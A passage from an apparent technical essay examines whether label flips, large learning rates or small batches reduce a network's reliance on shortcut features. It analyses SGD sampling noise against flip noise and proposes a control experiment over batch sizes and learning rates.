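With a ResNet-18, Barsbey and colleagues compared the learning rate with six alternatives:

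- batch size
- momentum
- a penalty on the absolute size of the parameters
- a penalty on their squared size
- focal loss, which reduces the weight of images the network already classifies confidently
- ASAM, a training method that looks for flat solutions.

A large learning rate matched or beat the alternatives on a combination of unbiased accuracy, use of the core feature and robustness to parameter removal. Adding one of the parameter penalties sometimes improved the result. The experiments included neither label noise nor label smoothing, so they don't show whether label flips work better or worse than a large learning rate.

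### A shortcut that SGD keeps

The proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar seems to support the opposite conclusion, since its network trains with mini-batch SGD and still ends up relying on the shortcut. The shortcut's weights eventually grow more slowly, but they don't shrink. Without the shortcut, the same amount of data would be enough to learn the core feature.

But the sampling noise in this model is very weak. The theorem requires batches much larger than the number of inputs, and the main simulation uses 5,000 examples per batch for 100 inputs. Its learning rate is 0.05, so η/B is 0.00001. The ratio was 100 times as large in Barsbey and colleagues' runs with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 100.

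The training is also "online", meaning that every batch consists of new examples. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, found that this changes the effect of batch size in image and language models. When training repeated the same data, small batches often led to a lower test loss. When the data was new or nearly so, larger batches did better after the same number of updates. Switching from small to large batches partway through soon brought the loss to the level expected from large batches alone. They measured ordinary test loss, not reliance on a shortcut, but their results suggest that the benefit of small batches may depend on seeing the same images again.

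In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a constant share of minority examples, the network eventually splits into two parts, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. It is an open question whether smaller batches would weaken the shortcut part.

### Sampling noise compared with flip noise

Sampling noise fades as a network fits its training images, but label flips keep producing noise. Without flips, the squared size of the gradient for a correctly labelled image with margin m is g²‖∇f‖², where g = 1/(1 + eᵐ) and ∇f is the sensitivity of the image's score to the parameters. At a margin of 6, g² is only 0.000006. Smith and colleagues note that once a model can fit all the training data perfectly, the modified loss has the same minima as the original loss. Sampling noise then no longer favours one perfect fit over another.

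With flips, the factor is g with probability 1 − ρ and g − 1 with probability ρ, so its average square is

(1 − ρ)g² + ρ(1 − g)² = (g − ρ)² + ρ(1 − ρ).

The first term is zero at the margin that minimises the expected loss, so it adds to the preference for equal margins. The second term never fades and is the same for every image, in both majority and minority groups. This constant noise drives the drift towards flat solutions, which may or may not avoid the shortcut.

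In *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) show for simple linear networks that mini-batch SGD shrinks first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs towards zero, and does so faster when the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) is larger. The shrinkage continues only while training keeps oscillating, for example because the labels are noisy. Label flips could therefore sustain this shrinkage after the network has fitted the images. However, the proof assumes that irrelevant inputs are uncorrelated with the label, so the result applies to random detail but not to a background that matches the label 95% of the time.

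Flips also work against the mechanism that Barsbey and colleagues propose. Suppose a classifier uses only the shortcut, which is right in 95% of images. Its margin is m on these majority images and −m on the minority images. The table shows the minority images' share of the total loss.

| Margin size m | Minority share, correct labels | Minority share, flips at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 7% |
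| 2 | 47% | 15% |
| 6 | 99% | 17% |

With correct labels, minority images dominate the loss as the model becomes more confident. With flips, confident predictions also produce a high loss on majority images whose labels have flipped, so the minority share of the loss can't rise above about 17%. If confident mistakes are what weakens a shortcut, flips should reduce the benefit of a large learning rate. The success of large learning rates is therefore only weak evidence that flips help, even though both make training noisier.

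### The missing control in the direct test

Seo and colleagues used batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.0001, and reported no runs with other values of either. This is a serious gap given the Waterbirds results above, where reducing the batch size from 256 to 8 raised worst-group accuracy by 11.5 points, about twice the gain from flips in the direct test. On CelebA, the best batch size gained 6.9 points over 256, about half the gain from flips on hair colour. These comparisons are rough because the networks and baselines differ.

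A better control would train with and without flips over the same grid of batch sizes and learning rates, using the same number of updates in every run. If the best run without flips matched the best run with them, flips would have no advantage over ordinary tuning. The grid could also help show how flips work. Flips limit the margin by an amount that doesn't depend on η/B, and their noise adds a penalty that does. If the benefit of flips comes from the noise penalty, it should grow with larger learning rates or smaller batches, at least until training becomes unstable. If it comes from the limit on the margin, it should stay about the same or shrink as the baseline improves.
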